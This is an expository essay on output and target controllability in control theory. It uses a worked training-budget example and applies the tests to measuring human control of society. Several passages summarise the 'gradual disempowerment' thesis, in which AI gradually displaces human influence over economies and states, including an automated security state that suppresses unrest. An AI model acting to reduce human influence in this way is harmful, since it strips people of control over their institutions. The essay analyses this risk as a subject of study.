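# Output and Target Controllability: Steering Only the Outcomes People Care About

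## States, levers and the demand to control everything

Control theory is the branch of engineering and mathematics that studies how inputs can steer a changing system. A system is fully controllable if its inputs can bring all its variables to any chosen values in finite time. Output controllability is weaker, requiring only that the inputs can bring certain quantities to any chosen values, wherever the rest of the system ends up. Target controllability is the case in which those quantities are the values of selected nodes in a network, such as particular genes in a cell or firms in an economy.

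Engineers developed these ideas for machines, and network scientists have since applied them to cells, power grids and, more tentatively, social systems. The ideas may also help in studying the effects of AI. AI systems are taking over more of the work through which people influence economies and governments, and some researchers fear that people will gradually lose that influence. To find out whether this is happening, we need to know what it means to have control over a society and how much control would be enough.

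### The linear model

In *On the General Theory of Control Systems* (1960), the engineer Rudolf Kalman defined the state of a system as the shortest list of numbers needed at present to predict the system's future behavior. For a falling stone, the list is its position and velocity. The stone's earlier path doesn't matter, because the list already includes everything about the past that affects the future. The usual symbol for the state is x, and n stands for the number of variables in it.

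A lever, written u, is an input that someone can set. Kalman's examples include the steering wheel of a car and the heat supply of a chemical reactor. An outcome is a quantity people care about. The equation y = Cx gives the outcomes from the state x, with each row of the matrix C defining one outcome as a weighted sum of state variables. Control theorists call y the output. Kalman used that word for whatever an instrument can measure directly, such as the speed of the car. The same equation applies to outcomes, but people may care about outcomes that nobody measures.

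The simplest model that ties these together is

x(k+1) = Ax(k) + Bu(k).

The state in the next period depends on the current state x, through the matrix A, and on the current lever settings u, through the matrix B. Each entry of A measures how strongly one variable affects another, and B specifies which variables the levers act on directly. In continuous time, the model is dx/dt = Ax + Bu.

The model is linear, so doubling a push doubles its effect, and the effects of separate pushes add up. Societies generally do not behave this way. Liu and Barabási (2016), in *Control principles of complex systems*, defend the linear case as a starting point, partly because a linear approximation can describe many systems well near an equilibrium. This is a reason to measure everything as a deviation from a baseline, and to distrust the model when the deviations grow large.

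### A training budget and two regions

Take a country whose government has one lever, the national training budget u. The budget pays for training places, x1. Training places raise employment in the North, x2, and in the South, x3. Northern employment raises northern tax revenue, x4. All values are deviations from a baseline, so u = −1 means a budget one unit below its usual level, and x3 = 0 means ordinary southern employment rather than none. Every variable keeps half its value from one period to the next, and every link has strength 1:

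```
x1(k+1) = 0.5 x1(k) + u(k)
x2(k+1) = 0.5 x2(k) + x1(k)
x3(k+1) = 0.5 x3(k) + x1(k)
x4(k+1) = 0.5 x4(k) + x2(k)
```

The numbers are invented. The matrix B is the column (1, 0, 0, 0) because the budget directly affects only training places. The matrix A has 0.5 along its diagonal and a 1 for each of the three links between variables. Can the government bring all four variables to any values it likes with this one lever?

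### Kalman's test

If the system starts at the baseline, x(0) = 0, its state after one period is Bu(0). After two periods it is ABu(0) + Bu(1), and after three it is A²Bu(0) + ABu(1) + Bu(2). Every state the levers can produce is therefore a mixture of the columns of B, AB, A²B and so on, in proportions set by the levers. If the system starts somewhere else, the equation adds a term for the fading influence of the starting point, but the levers can still push the state in the same directions.

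The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions among its columns. Someone who can walk north–south and east–west can reach any point of a flat field. A third path running north-east lets her reach no new points, so the rank of her three directions is 2. Under Kalman's test, the levers control the whole state if and only if the matrix [B, AB, ..., A^(n−1)B] has rank n. The list can stop at the power n−1 because, as Kalman showed for a single lever, once a column is a mixture of the earlier ones, so is every later column, and waiting longer adds no new direction.

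Strictly, Kalman's definition required only that the levers can bring any state to zero, which is not always the same as reaching any state from zero. Lecture notes from Purdue University describe a system that meets the definition because it returns to zero by itself within two periods, although its lever cannot reach every state. In discrete time, the two requirements are equivalent when A has an inverse, as it does in the training example.

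For the training budget, each column of the matrix gives the position of the country some periods after a single extra unit of spending:

| | B (after 1 period) | AB (after 2) | A²B (after 3) | A³B (after 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training places, x1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| Employment, North, x2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Employment, South, x3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Tax revenue, North, x4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 |

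The rows for North and South are identical, and the last column is a combination of the other three (1.5 times A²B, minus 0.75 times AB, plus 0.125 times B). The rank is 3, and full control would need 4. The government cannot steer the gap between the regions, x2 − x3. Training places affect both regions equally in every period, so subtracting the southern equation from the northern one cancels their effect and leaves a gap that halves each period whatever the budget. If the North starts 8 units ahead, it will be 4 ahead after one period, then 2, then 1.

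In the other directions, the single lever can do more than it seems. Suppose the government wants northern tax revenue one unit above baseline and everything else at baseline. It spends one unit more than usual, then one unit less, then a quarter of a unit more, and after three periods the state is exactly (0, 0, 0, 1). Because timing can stand in for extra levers, a shortage of levers does not by itself rule out full control. The government lacks full control in this country because of the fork, where one stream of training places feeds two regions that respond alike.

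Kalman described a version of the same fork in 1960. One input drives two identical units side by side, and it can steer their sum but not a suitably weighted difference between them. He pointed out that the usual engineering calculation hid this problem, because engineers cancelled a common factor and were left with a description of the sum alone, which looked complete. A minister who watched only total employment would make the same mistake about the training budget. *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems* (Kalman, 1963) then showed that even when the rank is less than n, it equals the number of controllable state variables in suitable coordinates. In the training example, these could be training places, total employment and northern tax revenue, with the regional gap as the uncontrollable variable.

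Liu and Barabási illustrate geometrically that when a hub drives two other nodes, those two always move together, so the system never leaves a plane within its three-dimensional space. They fix this by sending a second, independent signal to one of the two nodes. A separate employment budget for the south would give the government such a signal and raise the rank to 4.

A slight difference between the regions would also raise the rank, but it would be much less useful. If southern employment keeps 0.6 of its value each period and northern employment keeps 0.5, the rank rises to 4, and the government can in principle set the regions independently. But to raise northern employment by one unit after four periods, with everything else at baseline, it must set the budget at −100, +150, −74 and +12, and along the way employment in both regions falls 100 units below baseline. Kalman's test allows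 this because it places no limit on the lever settings or on what happens between the start and the finish.

### Full control of a society

Engineers had a good reason to want control of the whole state. Kalman wanted a rule that would minimize a machine's summed squared errors, with every state variable counting towards the error. He proved that such a rule exists, however heavily one weights later errors against earlier ones, if and only if the machine is completely controllable. He also noted that when only one combination of variables counts, the best rule may leave the machine unstable. Full control is therefore sensible for an aircraft, since there is no reason to leave any part of it uncontrolled.

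Full control of a society is out of reach. The state of a country, in Kalman's sense, would have to include every person's job, savings, health and opinions, and everything else that affects what people will do next. Governments have perhaps thousands of levers. The training budget example shows that having fewer levers than state variables does not by itself rule out full control, but it also shows the usual obstacle. Most public levers push on many people at once and in the same way, as general laws and national budgets are supposed to. If one lever pushes equally on a million people who respond identically, it can move their average but none of the 999,999 independent differences between them. Real people do not respond identically, and on paper those small differences restore some of the lost rank, in the same way that the 0.6 did.

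Research on large networks supports the same conclusion. Liu and Barabási observe that full control is always possible by steering each node individually, but they call this costly and typically impractical. *A Distance-Based Approach to Strong Target Control of Dynamical Networks* (van Waarde, 2016) adds that in large networks with many links per node, guaranteeing full control whatever the strengths of the links requires steering a substantial number of nodes directly. With only a few inputs, the effort becomes prohibitive, according to *Energy Scaling of Targeted Optimal Control of Complex Networks* (2016). Control of the whole state is also often unnecessary, according to *Functional target controllability of networks* (2019), which is another reason to focus on selected variables. These results and judgements concern networks in general and none of them measures a society, but it is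 hard to see why a society would be easier to control.

If a government did pass the test, it could bring every variable in its society to any value, including whom people live with, what they believe and whether they protest. Most of what a society contains is people's private lives, and it is tolerable in good part because nobody can control them.

Controllability also matters politically, because it is always relative to a set of levers and so to whoever holds them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) observe in *Gradual Disempowerment* that governments have always needed human soldiers, police and officials, who can question or refuse orders, and that this has kept even autocratic states tied to some extent to the people they rule. The ruler's levers do not reach this discretion, but AI could remove it. The paper describes a state whose automated surveillance and security forces predict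 unrest and shut it down before it can put pressure on anyone. Such a state would come closer to passing Kalman's test, and its citizens would have lost most of the control they had.

### The gradual disempowerment thesis

The worry about the state is part of a broader argument by Kulveit and colleagues that humanity could gradually lose its influence over the economy, culture and the state, without a sudden leap in AI capabilities or a coordinated power grab by AI. They hold that these three systems broadly produce what people want now, but nothing inherent in them guarantees this. People keep them serving human interests partly through deliberate acts such as voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and partly without trying, because the systems cannot run without human labour and thought. Both kinds of influence weaken as AI replaces human participation. Where a system already rewards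 outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively. The damage also spreads between systems, since economic power brings political influence, which brings more economic power. Eventually people would be unable to command resources or influence outcomes in any meaningful way, and Kulveit and colleagues think human extinction could plausibly follow.

This argument rests on mechanisms and historical parallels. Its best parallel is the rentier state, which lives on oil or similar revenue and tends to grow more independent of its citizens because it doesn't need their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues concede that it is hard to recognise how much human participation matters, because nobody has ever seen it absent. That may explain why people overlook the danger, but it also means there is little direct evidence for the argument's central step.

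Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay prosperous while AI systems make more and more of the economic decisions, from absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet basic needs in a rich economy. They also call for ways to measure human influence, including AI's share of national output. Kalman's test can't help identify which loss of control would matter if the thesis is right, because people have never controlled the whole state of their society. A society that failed the test before AI will keep failing it, however much influence people keep or lose.

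Watching the rank instead, and treating any fall as a loss, gives the wrong answer in the training example. Suppose that southern employers turn to AI systems and stop hiring trainees, so training places no longer affect southern employment. The government can no longer do anything for southern employment, yet the rank is still 3, because the budget still moves training places, northern employment and northern tax revenue independently. The government has even gained power over the regional gap, since only the North now responds. Suppose instead that the southern link holds, but northern tax revenue comes to depend on the profits of AI firms rather than on northern employment. The rank then falls to 2, although the government can steer employment in both regions exactly as well as before.

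A southern worker would presumably think the collapse of hiring was by far the worse change. Kulveit and colleagues might worry more about the tax revenue, because they expect a state that does not depend on its citizens' work for revenue to have less reason to listen to them. This dispute is about which rows belong in the outcome matrix C. The rank in Kalman's test for the state cannot settle it, because that test does not use C.

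## The test for steering chosen outcomes

A system is output controllable if, from any starting state, its inputs can bring all p outcomes to any chosen values in finite time. Multiplying Kalman's matrix by C turns his test for state controllability into a test for output controllability.

### Deriving the test

From the baseline, the state after k periods is a mixture of the columns of B, AB, ..., A^(k−1)B. The outcomes are C times the state, so they are the same mixture of the columns of CB, CAB, ..., CA^(k−1)B. The levers can reach every combination of p values if and only if these columns contain p independent directions. As in Kalman's test, waiting longer than n periods adds no direction. The levers can therefore bring the p outcomes to any values if and only if

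rank [CB, CAB, ..., CA^(n−1)B] = p.

From any other starting state, the levers must make up the difference between the target y* and CA^k x(0), the outcomes that would follow if the levers were not used. The starting state therefore affects which settings a government needs but not the result of the test.

For the training budget, each outcome's row in the new matrix is a weighted sum of rows in Kalman's:

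| Outcome | CB | CAB | CA²B | CA³B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training places, x1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| Employment, North, x2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Tax revenue, North, x4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Average employment, (x2 + x3)/2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Regional gap, x2 − x3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The rows for training places, northern employment and northern tax revenue are independent because each row's first nonzero entry comes one period later than that of the row above. They therefore have rank 3, so the single lever can steer all three outcomes together. Suppose the government starts at the baseline and wants northern employment one unit higher after three periods, with training places and tax revenue unchanged. It spends the usual budget in the first period, one unit more than usual in the second and half a unit less than usual in the third.

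### The average and the gap

Average employment alone has rank 1, so the government can steer it. The gap between the regions has rank 0. To see what this means in practice, suppose northern employment starts 8 units above the baseline and everything else starts at the baseline. The table gives employment two periods later for different budgets in the first period. (The second period's budget has not yet had time to affect employment.)

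| Budget in period 1 | North | South | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0 | −2 | −1 | 2 |
| −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 2 |
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| +1 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| +9 | 11 | 9 | 10 | 2 |

The government can set average employment at any level, but the gap between the regions is 2 in every row. The same lever therefore gives it full control if people care about average employment, but none if they care about equality between the regions.

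Relabelling the outcomes does not remove this limit. A set of independent outcomes fails the test exactly when there is a weighted sum of them, with weights not all zero, that no lever affects in any period. In the training example, the only such sums are the gap and its multiples. The government can therefore set southern employment and northern tax revenue together, because no combination of the two gives the gap. It cannot set northern employment and the national average together, because twice the difference between them is the gap, x2 − x3.

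Some gaps can be controlled. Danhane (2022), in *Contrôlabilité en sortie*, gives the example of putting a certain distance between two cars at a given moment. The state contains two positions and two speeds, the levers are the two engines' forces, and the only outcome is the difference in position. In Danhane's equations, CB is zero because a force changes a car's speed before it changes its position. CAB is (1/m1, −1/m2), where m1 and m2 are the cars' masses, so the rank is 1 and the distance is controllable. Unlike the training budget, each engine affects only one side of the gap, so the driver of the first car could set the distance without any lever on the second, provided the second car moves predictably.

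### How control of outcomes relates to control of the state

If the rows of C are independent, full control of the state guarantees control of the outcomes, because the levers can produce every state and every list of p outcome values has some state that yields it. If the rows are not independent, there may be no such state. For example, when C lists northern employment, southern employment and their total, nobody can set the three to 1, 1 and 5. *On the Popov-Belevitch-Hautus tests for functional observability and output controllability* (Montanari, Duan and Motter, 2024) requires the rank to equal the rank of C, which gives the same answer when the rows are independent and ignores redundant rows when they are not.

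Outcomes can be steerable even when the full state is not controllable. The training budget steers three outcomes without controlling the four-variable state, and the first driver steers the distance without controlling the second car. *Obtaining Structural Network Controllability with Higher-Order Local Dynamics* (Peruzzo, Baggio and Ticozzi, 2025) gives larger examples, including a branching tree with one lever at its root. Each branching node has two internal variables, each end node has one, and each node has one outcome. A tree with four end nodes has ten state variables and seven outcomes. For suitable link strengths, the lever can bring all seven outcomes to any values, although it cannot control the full ten-variable state.

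However, a clever choice of outcomes cannot create control, because the rank for the outcomes is never higher than the rank for the state. The rank for the training budget is 3, so this government could not steer any set of four independent outcomes.

### Origins, and a confusion about the starting point

The test for outcomes is about as old as Kalman's test for the state. Danhane credits J. Bertram and P. Sarachik with introducing output controllability in 1960, for systems that move in discrete periods, and with extending Kalman's rank condition to it. Their paper, *On optimal computer control*, appeared in the same volume of conference proceedings as Kalman's. A few years later, E. Kreindler and Sarachik treated systems whose coefficients change over time and outcomes that depend directly on the levers as well as on the state. For example, each unit of spending immediately lowers a budget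 surplus. The equation for such outcomes is y = Cx + Du, and the matrix in the rank test gains D as an extra block.

Danhane remarks that output controllability has never attracted as much interest as state controllability, and that researchers still cite a mistaken result about it. In the 1970s, C.-T. Chen defined output controllability from a starting outcome instead of a starting state, and stated without proof that the same rank condition was necessary and sufficient. Danhane shows that the condition is not necessary and is sufficient only in special cases.

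The problem with Chen's definition is that many different states can produce the same outcome. Suppose average employment is at the baseline. If training places are at the baseline too, employment will stay there next period. If there are 2 extra training places, employment will be 2 units higher next period, whatever the government now spends. A government that knew only average employment could not work out which budget would bring employment to a target. Danhane replaces Chen's definition with two precise ones. "Simple" controllability requires that the levers can bring the outcome to the target from at least one of the states that produce the starting outcome, while "global" controllability requires that they can do so from every such state. Bertram and Sarachik's rank test applies to known starting states. It guarantees that suitable lever settings exist for each one, but finding them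 requires knowing the state, or enough of it.

### The same test with the Gramian

Many papers state the condition through the controllability Gramian W. Over N periods it is

W = BB^T + (AB)(AB)^T + ... + (A^(N−1)B)(A^(N−1)B)^T,

where the superscript T means that rows and columns change places. The Gramian adds up the pushes that the levers can give the state, in squared form, so that pushes in opposite directions do not cancel. The output Gramian CWC^T does the same for the outcomes. It has p rows and p columns, and if N is at least n, the system is output controllable if and only if this matrix has an inverse.

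For a list of weights v, one per outcome, the output Gramian CWC^T gives a number, v^T(CWC^T)v, that is the sum of the squares of all the pushes on the weighted sum of outcomes. This number is zero only if every push is zero, which means that no lever ever moves that weighted sum. The Gramian lacks an inverse exactly when this happens for some nonzero v, which is the same failure that the rank test detects.

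Over four periods, the output Gramian for average employment is 0² + 1² + 1² + 0.75² = 2.5625, which has an inverse. The Gramian for the gap is 0, which has no inverse. The Gramian for northern and southern employment together is a two-by-two matrix whose entries are all 2.5625. It has no inverse either, because its rows are identical.

Montanari and colleagues prove that an inverse of the output Gramian is enough by using it in a formula for lever settings that bring the outcomes exactly to their targets. Sato (2025), in *Controllability Allocation Scores for Targeted Network Intervention*, notes that in continuous time the result does not depend on how long the levers have to act. In discrete periods, they may need a minimum time. The training budget needs three periods to affect northern tax revenue, so over two periods that outcome has an output Gramian of 0. The Gramian also determines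 how much effort steering takes, but this test depends only on whether the inverse exists.

### The eigenvalue test and its failures

Both forms of the test use high powers of A, which causes numerical problems in large systems. If each of 1,000 variables keeps half its value from one period to the next, the last block of the rank test contains terms in 0.5^999, which is about 10^−301. Rounding errors can easily hide whether columns with such small entries are independent. Montanari and colleagues therefore favour eigenvalue tests for large networks, since these apply directly to A and B.

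The long-established Popov-Belevitch-Hautus test checks whether the levers can control the whole state. It uses weighted sums of the state variables that evolve on their own. Let w be a nonzero list of weights, so that w^T x is a weighted sum of the state variables. If w^T A = λw^T, then without any levers this sum is multiplied by λ in each period, whatever the individual variables do. The number λ is an eigenvalue of A. The regional gap is a sum of this kind, with λ = 0.5. If w^T B = 0 as well, no lever can move the sum. In the version given in LTH's *2019 Linear System Lecture 3* (2019), the levers control the whole state if and only if no w meets both conditions. Equivalently, the matrix [λI − A, B] must have rank n for every λ, where I is the identity matrix. Only the eigenvalues of A need checking, because λI − A has full rank at every other value.

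The obvious way to adapt this test to outcomes is to multiply by C and require that

rank C[λI − A, B] = p for every λ.

M. Schönlein proposed this condition in 2023, and Montanari and colleagues showed that it is necessary but not sufficient. If a system fails it, the levers cannot steer the outcomes, but passing does not guarantee that they can. In the counterexample by Montanari and colleagues, x3 drives x2, x2 drives x1, and the lever pushes only x1. The outcome is x2, which the lever cannot affect because x1 does not influence x2. Yet the system passes, because C[λI − A, B] is the row (0, λ, −1, 0), which is never all zeros.

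Peruzzo and colleagues give an even simpler counterexample:

A = diag(1, 0), B = 0, C = [1 1].

A discrete-time system has two variables, and the outcome is their sum. B is zero, so the inputs have no effect. The first variable keeps its value forever, and the second drops to zero after one period. The matrix C[λI − A, B] is (λ − 1, λ, 0), which has rank 1 for every λ because λ cannot be both 1 and 0. The system therefore passes the test based on this matrix, even though its outcome cannot be steered. The rank test gives the right answer, since CB and CAB are both zero.

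The simple condition fails because it detects an unreachable combination of outcomes only if that combination evolves on its own, at a single rate λ. In the diag(1, 0) example, each variable evolves on its own, but their sum does not because the variables have different rates. In the chain example, x2 does not evolve on its own because it depends on x3.

Montanari and colleagues offered conditions under which the simple test would be valid. One is that every combination of state variables that the levers cannot affect must also be a combination of the outcomes. This condition is correct but not much help. If such a combination exists, the levers cannot steer all the outcomes independently, so the outcomes must fail the test. If none exists, the levers control the whole state, and any independent outcomes must pass.

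They also claimed that the simple test is valid whenever A is diagonalizable, meaning that the whole state can be rewritten as variables that each evolve on their own. That would have been much more useful, but the 2025 counterexample refutes it, because its matrix, diag(1, 0), is already in this form. The proof mistakenly treats the union of the eigenspaces of A^T as the whole space. In the counterexample, the eigenspaces are the two axes of a plane, and the direction (1, 1), which defines the outcome, lies on neither.

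Peruzzo and colleagues prove a narrower result for fewer than n independent outcomes. If only one eigenvalue belongs to a combination that the levers cannot move, it is enough to check the rank of C[λI − A, B] at that eigenvalue. The restriction to one eigenvalue excludes their counterexample, where both eigenvalues belong to such combinations. The result requires a further condition for systems in which variables with the same λ drive one another in a chain. Roughly, if the levers do not directly push the variable at the head of such a chain, that variable must be a combination of the outcomes. Diagonalizable systems have no such chains, so they meet this condition automatically.

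The training example qualifies because its chain runs from training places to employment to tax revenue, the budget acts directly on training places, and 0.5 is the only eigenvalue. At λ = 0.5, the rows for training places, northern employment and northern tax revenue are (0, 0, 0, 0, 1), (−1, 0, 0, 0, 0) and (0, −1, 0, 0, 0), which have rank 3. The row for the gap is all zeros. Both results agree with the rank test.

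For systems with several uncontrollable eigenvalues, Peruzzo and colleagues put all the eigenvalues into one larger matrix, along with a block for the directions that C ignores, and require that matrix to have full rank. For diag(1, 0), it has four rows but only rank 3, so the system correctly fails the test. This version still needs the condition on chains. Before any of these repairs, Danhane, Lohéac and Jungers (2020) had extended the eigenvalue test to outcomes in *Characterizations of output controllability for LTI systems*. The general form that Peruzzo and colleagues take from that work needs neither condition. For each eigenvalue, one collects every combination that the levers never reach, including those further down the chains, and then checks whether any combination of the outcomes lies in the sum of these collections. This brings matrix powers back into the calculation, though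 often only low ones.

The simple test's only errors are false passes. These are the worse kind of error for anyone who wants to know whether people control something, because people with no way to affect an outcome could appear to have full control of it. For a model small enough that rounding is not a problem, the original rank test is safer.

### Variables outside the list

Even when the chosen outcomes pass the test, steering them can have bad results for everything that C leaves out. In the earlier example of the country where northern employment starts 8 units above the baseline, suppose the government wants to end the boom and chooses northern employment and training places as its outcomes. The rank is 2, so they pass. The government spends 2 units less than usual in the first period and 1 unit more in the second, which brings both outcomes exactly to the baseline. Southern employment,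 which started at the baseline, is now 2 units below it.

The test does not take the South's loss into account, and would not even if the loss were 2,000 units. No budget can avoid the harm, because whenever northern employment is at the baseline, southern employment is below it by the size of the gap. The South would lose much less if the government waited until the fifth period to reach its target, when the gap would have shrunk to 0.25. The test does not distinguish between the two plans because it requires only that the outcomes reach their targets at some finite time. The lever has one unused direction, which the government could use to steer northern tax revenue as well, but not to protect the South.

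In other systems, variables outside C may keep growing after the outcomes have reached their targets, which is worse than ending at a bad value. Kalman warned about unstable machines that behave this way. Controlling the whole state avoids this problem because it includes every variable.

The government could add southern employment to its list of outcomes. The list would then fail the test, because the gap is a combination of northern and southern employment, and the failure would reveal a conflict that the shorter list had hidden. But adding every variable through which somebody might be harmed would move the government back towards having to control the system's whole state, which no government can do, so somebody has to decide which variables to include.

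## Deciding which outcomes count

The matrix C has one row for each outcome someone chose to list, and the test result depends on those rows as much as on the levers. A minister who lists only average employment can truthfully report that the training budget controls everything on her list. If her successor adds the regional gap, which the budget cannot affect, the same budget fails the test, even though nobody has gained or lost any power. Whoever writes C decides what counts as human control, and few people are likely to notice because choosing rows looks like a technical detail.

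A poor choice of outcomes does the most harm when familiar statistics look good. Kulveit and colleagues expect that during relative disempowerment, GDP could grow and technology could advance quickly while the growth became less and less connected to what people need. If C contained only GDP, a government that could still raise and lower GDP would pass, even if almost all output went to running AI systems.

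### Aggregates, duplicates and splits

A row of C can be a single variable, such as southern employment, or an aggregate, such as a national average. Aggregates are much easier to steer. The training budget can steer every weighted sum of northern and southern employment except multiples of the gap between the two. Similarly, if the levers move at least one component of a composite index of national success, the government can steer the index for almost any choice of weights, even when it cannot steer the components separately.

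A government fails the test, however powerful it is, if one outcome on the list is a weighted sum of others. For example, the New Zealand Parliament's *Public Finance Amendment Act 2026* (2026) requires the government to state long-term objectives for at least five fiscal variables. The default five are operating expenses, operating revenues, the balance between the two, debt and net worth. Because the balance is revenues minus expenses, even a government with complete control of the public finances would fail a test on all five. Montanari and colleagues' version of the test avoids this problem by ignoring the redundant row.

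That remedy works only for exact duplicates. The OECD, a group of 38 mostly rich countries, tracks both average life satisfaction and the share of people who rate theirs 4 or below out of 10. These are different measures, so they count as two rows, but they probably tend to move together. If they do, the rank still counts them as separately controllable, even though a government could control them separately only with enormous pushes, as with the two regions that kept 0.5 and 0.6 of their employment.

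A pass or a fail is a coarse result, so one might prefer a score. The reachable share is the number of independent directions in which the levers can move the outcomes, divided by the number of outcomes. For the training budget, it varies widely with the list:

| Outcomes on the list | Independent directions | Number of outcomes | Reachable share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average employment | 1 | 1 | 100% |
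| Employment in the North and the South | 1 | 2 | 50% |
| Employment in the North and in four southern districts that respond alike | 1 | 5 | 20% |
| Employment in the North and the South, training places | 2 | 3 | 67% |
| Average employment, training places, northern tax revenue | 3 | 3 | 100% |

Splitting the South into districts lowers the score, and adding something that the budget moves directly raises it. Official lists change in this way. A review by Britain's statistics office increased its national wellbeing measures from 44 to 60, according to the What Works Centre for Wellbeing's *OECD and wellbeing frameworks from inspiration to facilitation and collaboration*. If British levers could move those measures in 40 independent directions both before and after the review, the reachable share would have fallen from 91% to 67%, even though the levers were no weaker. Scores from different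 years are comparable only if they use the same list.

### Averages of groups

One row per group is a middle option between one national average and a row for every person. Ten regional training budgets, each affecting only its own region, could steer ten regional averages however many people lived there. Inequality within each region would not be among the target outcomes.

Sometimes group averages form a small system of their own. This happens when CA = HC for some matrix H, because the outcomes then follow

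y(k+1) = Hy(k) + CBu(k),

and Kalman's test on this smaller system gives the same answer as the outcome test on the full one. Training places and average employment qualify. Next period's average is half the present average plus the present number of training places, whatever the split between the regions. If the South keeps 0.6 of its employment and the North 0.5, the split starts to matter. The next average is then 0.55 times the present one, plus training places, minus 0.025 times the gap. With the North 8 units ahead, a model that left out the gap would predict an average 0.2 units too high.

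The same difficulty arises in large networks. Ghoroghchian, Anguluri and Dasarathy (2022), in *Controllability of Coarsely Measured Networked Linear Dynamical Systems (Extended Version)*, ask when coarse summaries are enough to judge how controllable a network is. They assume that the network contains communities, and that the chance of a link between two nodes depends only on which communities the nodes belong to. Their analysis suggests that accurate estimates need some structure of this kind. Their measure, "average controllability", describes how strongly inputs move a network on average across all directions, so it doesn't show that anyone can steer a group's average. Their result is still a reason to avoid drawing conclusions from national statistics when the groups behind them are arbitrary.

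Grouping nodes can make steering easier even when the aim is to control every node. Pasqualetti, Zampieri and Bullo (2013), in *Controllability Metrics, Limitations and Algorithms for Complex Networks*, study stable networks whose links are equally strong in both directions. They find that, with enough directly controlled nodes, the effort depends only on how controllable each cluster is and how strongly the clusters affect one another. *Clustering-Based Average State Observer Design for Large-Scale Network Systems* (2022) is about estimating the average state of each cluster. Its references include work on building temperatures, on traffic density in Grenoble, and on controlling an average together with the deviation from it, which corresponds to the regional gap.

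### Three official lists

Governments and international bodies already publish lists of outcomes, but they use them to monitor progress, not to test control. One of the largest lists covers the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, which all 193 member states adopted in 2015. The UN Statistics Division's *SDG Indicators* lists 251 indicators, but only 234 are unique because 13 appear under two or three targets. A matrix C with all 251 rows would fail the output controllability test because of the repeated rows alone.

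The IAEG-SDGs' *Lessons from a Decade of Sustainable Development Goal Monitoring* (2026), a review by the expert group that selected the indicators, describes how they were chosen. Governments first negotiated 17 goals and 169 targets, after consultations that included a survey with over 7 million responses. National statistical offices then led the choice of indicators but could not change the targets, only about 30% of which specify a number to reach. International agencies and civil society groups took part as observers. At early meetings, civil society, academics and businesses could only read out joint statements at the end of each session, but campaigners later helped add conflict-related deaths to the indicators.

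What can be measured also limits which outcomes get listed. The UN Statistics Division's *2025 Comprehensive Review* aimed to keep the number of indicators constant, and required any new one to have an agreed method and data for at least 40% of the countries where it is relevant. These rules are sensible for a monitoring system, but using them to write C would exclude anything people care about that few countries measure.

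The OECD's own list is shorter, and its staff have more say over it. Its *Reader's guide* describes more than 80 indicators covering 11 dimensions of present wellbeing and four kinds of resources for the future. The OECD last revised the whole list in 2020, after consulting stakeholders. It picks 36 of these as headline indicators, using criteria such as balance, policy relevance and data quality. Of the 36, 11 measure average outcomes, 12 cover future resources, and 13 measure inequality or deprivation. The OECD says it includes the last group because national averages often hide large inequalities.

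The OECD's 2024 edition dropped the gap in life expectancy between more and less educated people from its headline indicators and added deaths from suicide, alcohol and drugs. A government that could reduce these deaths nationwide but could not narrow the life expectancy gap would do better on the new list.

New Zealand's Treasury introduced its Living Standards Framework in 2011. The framework has 12 domains of wellbeing, six kinds of institution and four kinds of wealth. In *The Living Standards Framework Dashboard*, the Treasury places several indicators under these 22 headings and describes the indicators as the ones it believes are most important. In 2021 it revised the framework to give more weight to children and culture, including Māori and Pacific ideas of wellbeing.

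The New Zealand Parliament's *Public Finance (Wellbeing) Amendment Act 2020* (2020) required governments to explain their wellbeing objectives alongside their fiscal strategy. The 2026 Act repealed that duty from 1 July, along with the Treasury's duty to report on wellbeing. In the New Zealand National Party's *Fiscal responsibility and disclosure beefed up* (2026), finance minister Nicola Willis argues that a strong economy and better public services advance wellbeing anyway. The Treasury supported the repeal. Pundit's *Why Wellbeing?*, a critical blog post, quotes the Treasury's view that the duties had added complexity and that it was "unclear" whether they had made governments more accountable. If Willis is right, the fiscal rows can serve as proxies for the wellbeing rows. But controlling a cause controls its effects only while the link between them holds, and Kulveit and colleagues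 expect AI to weaken the link between economic growth and human welfare.

Members of the public answered surveys and joined consultations on some of these lists, but governments and officials made the final choices in all three cases.

### People disagree

No neutral procedure can reliably turn people's different views into one list. Suppose three citizens have to choose a single headline outcome from average employment, the regional gap and northern tax revenue. Anna ranks employment first, then the gap, then revenue. Ben's order is gap, revenue, employment, and Carla's is revenue, employment, gap. Two of the three prefer employment to the gap, two prefer the gap to revenue, and two prefer revenue to employment, so each outcome loses a majority vote to one of the others.

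The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that this problem extends beyond majority voting. With three or more options, no rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a consistent collective ranking while meeting three modest conditions. The rule must follow unanimous preferences, compare any two options only by how people rank those two, and not let one person always decide.

The best reply is that C can list outcomes such as employment, the gap and revenue without ranking them. Citizens who disagree about how high taxes should be can still agree that people should be able to set them. This makes Arrow's theorem much less of a problem, but the disagreement returns when the combined list fails the controllability test. The training budget can steer Anna's and Carla's first choices but not Ben's, so the list passes only if somebody decides that Ben's outcome doesn't count.

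Another option is to test each person's list separately and publish the range of results. The OECD (2025) does something similar with its Better Life Index, which compares countries using the weight each user gives to different aspects of life. A test of control would have to keep each person's outcomes as separate rows, because almost any weighted index passes the test. The results would show whose concerns nobody can act on, which seems more useful than a single national verdict, although they would not settle which concerns should have priority.

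### Preferences adapt

What people want depends partly on what they think they can get. The philosopher Jon Elster compared this to the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Suppose C contains northern and southern employment, and the reachable share is 50%. After years in which no policy closes the gap, southerners stop expecting jobs, and southern employment drops out of C. The reachable share rises to 100%, even though what the government can do hasn't changed.

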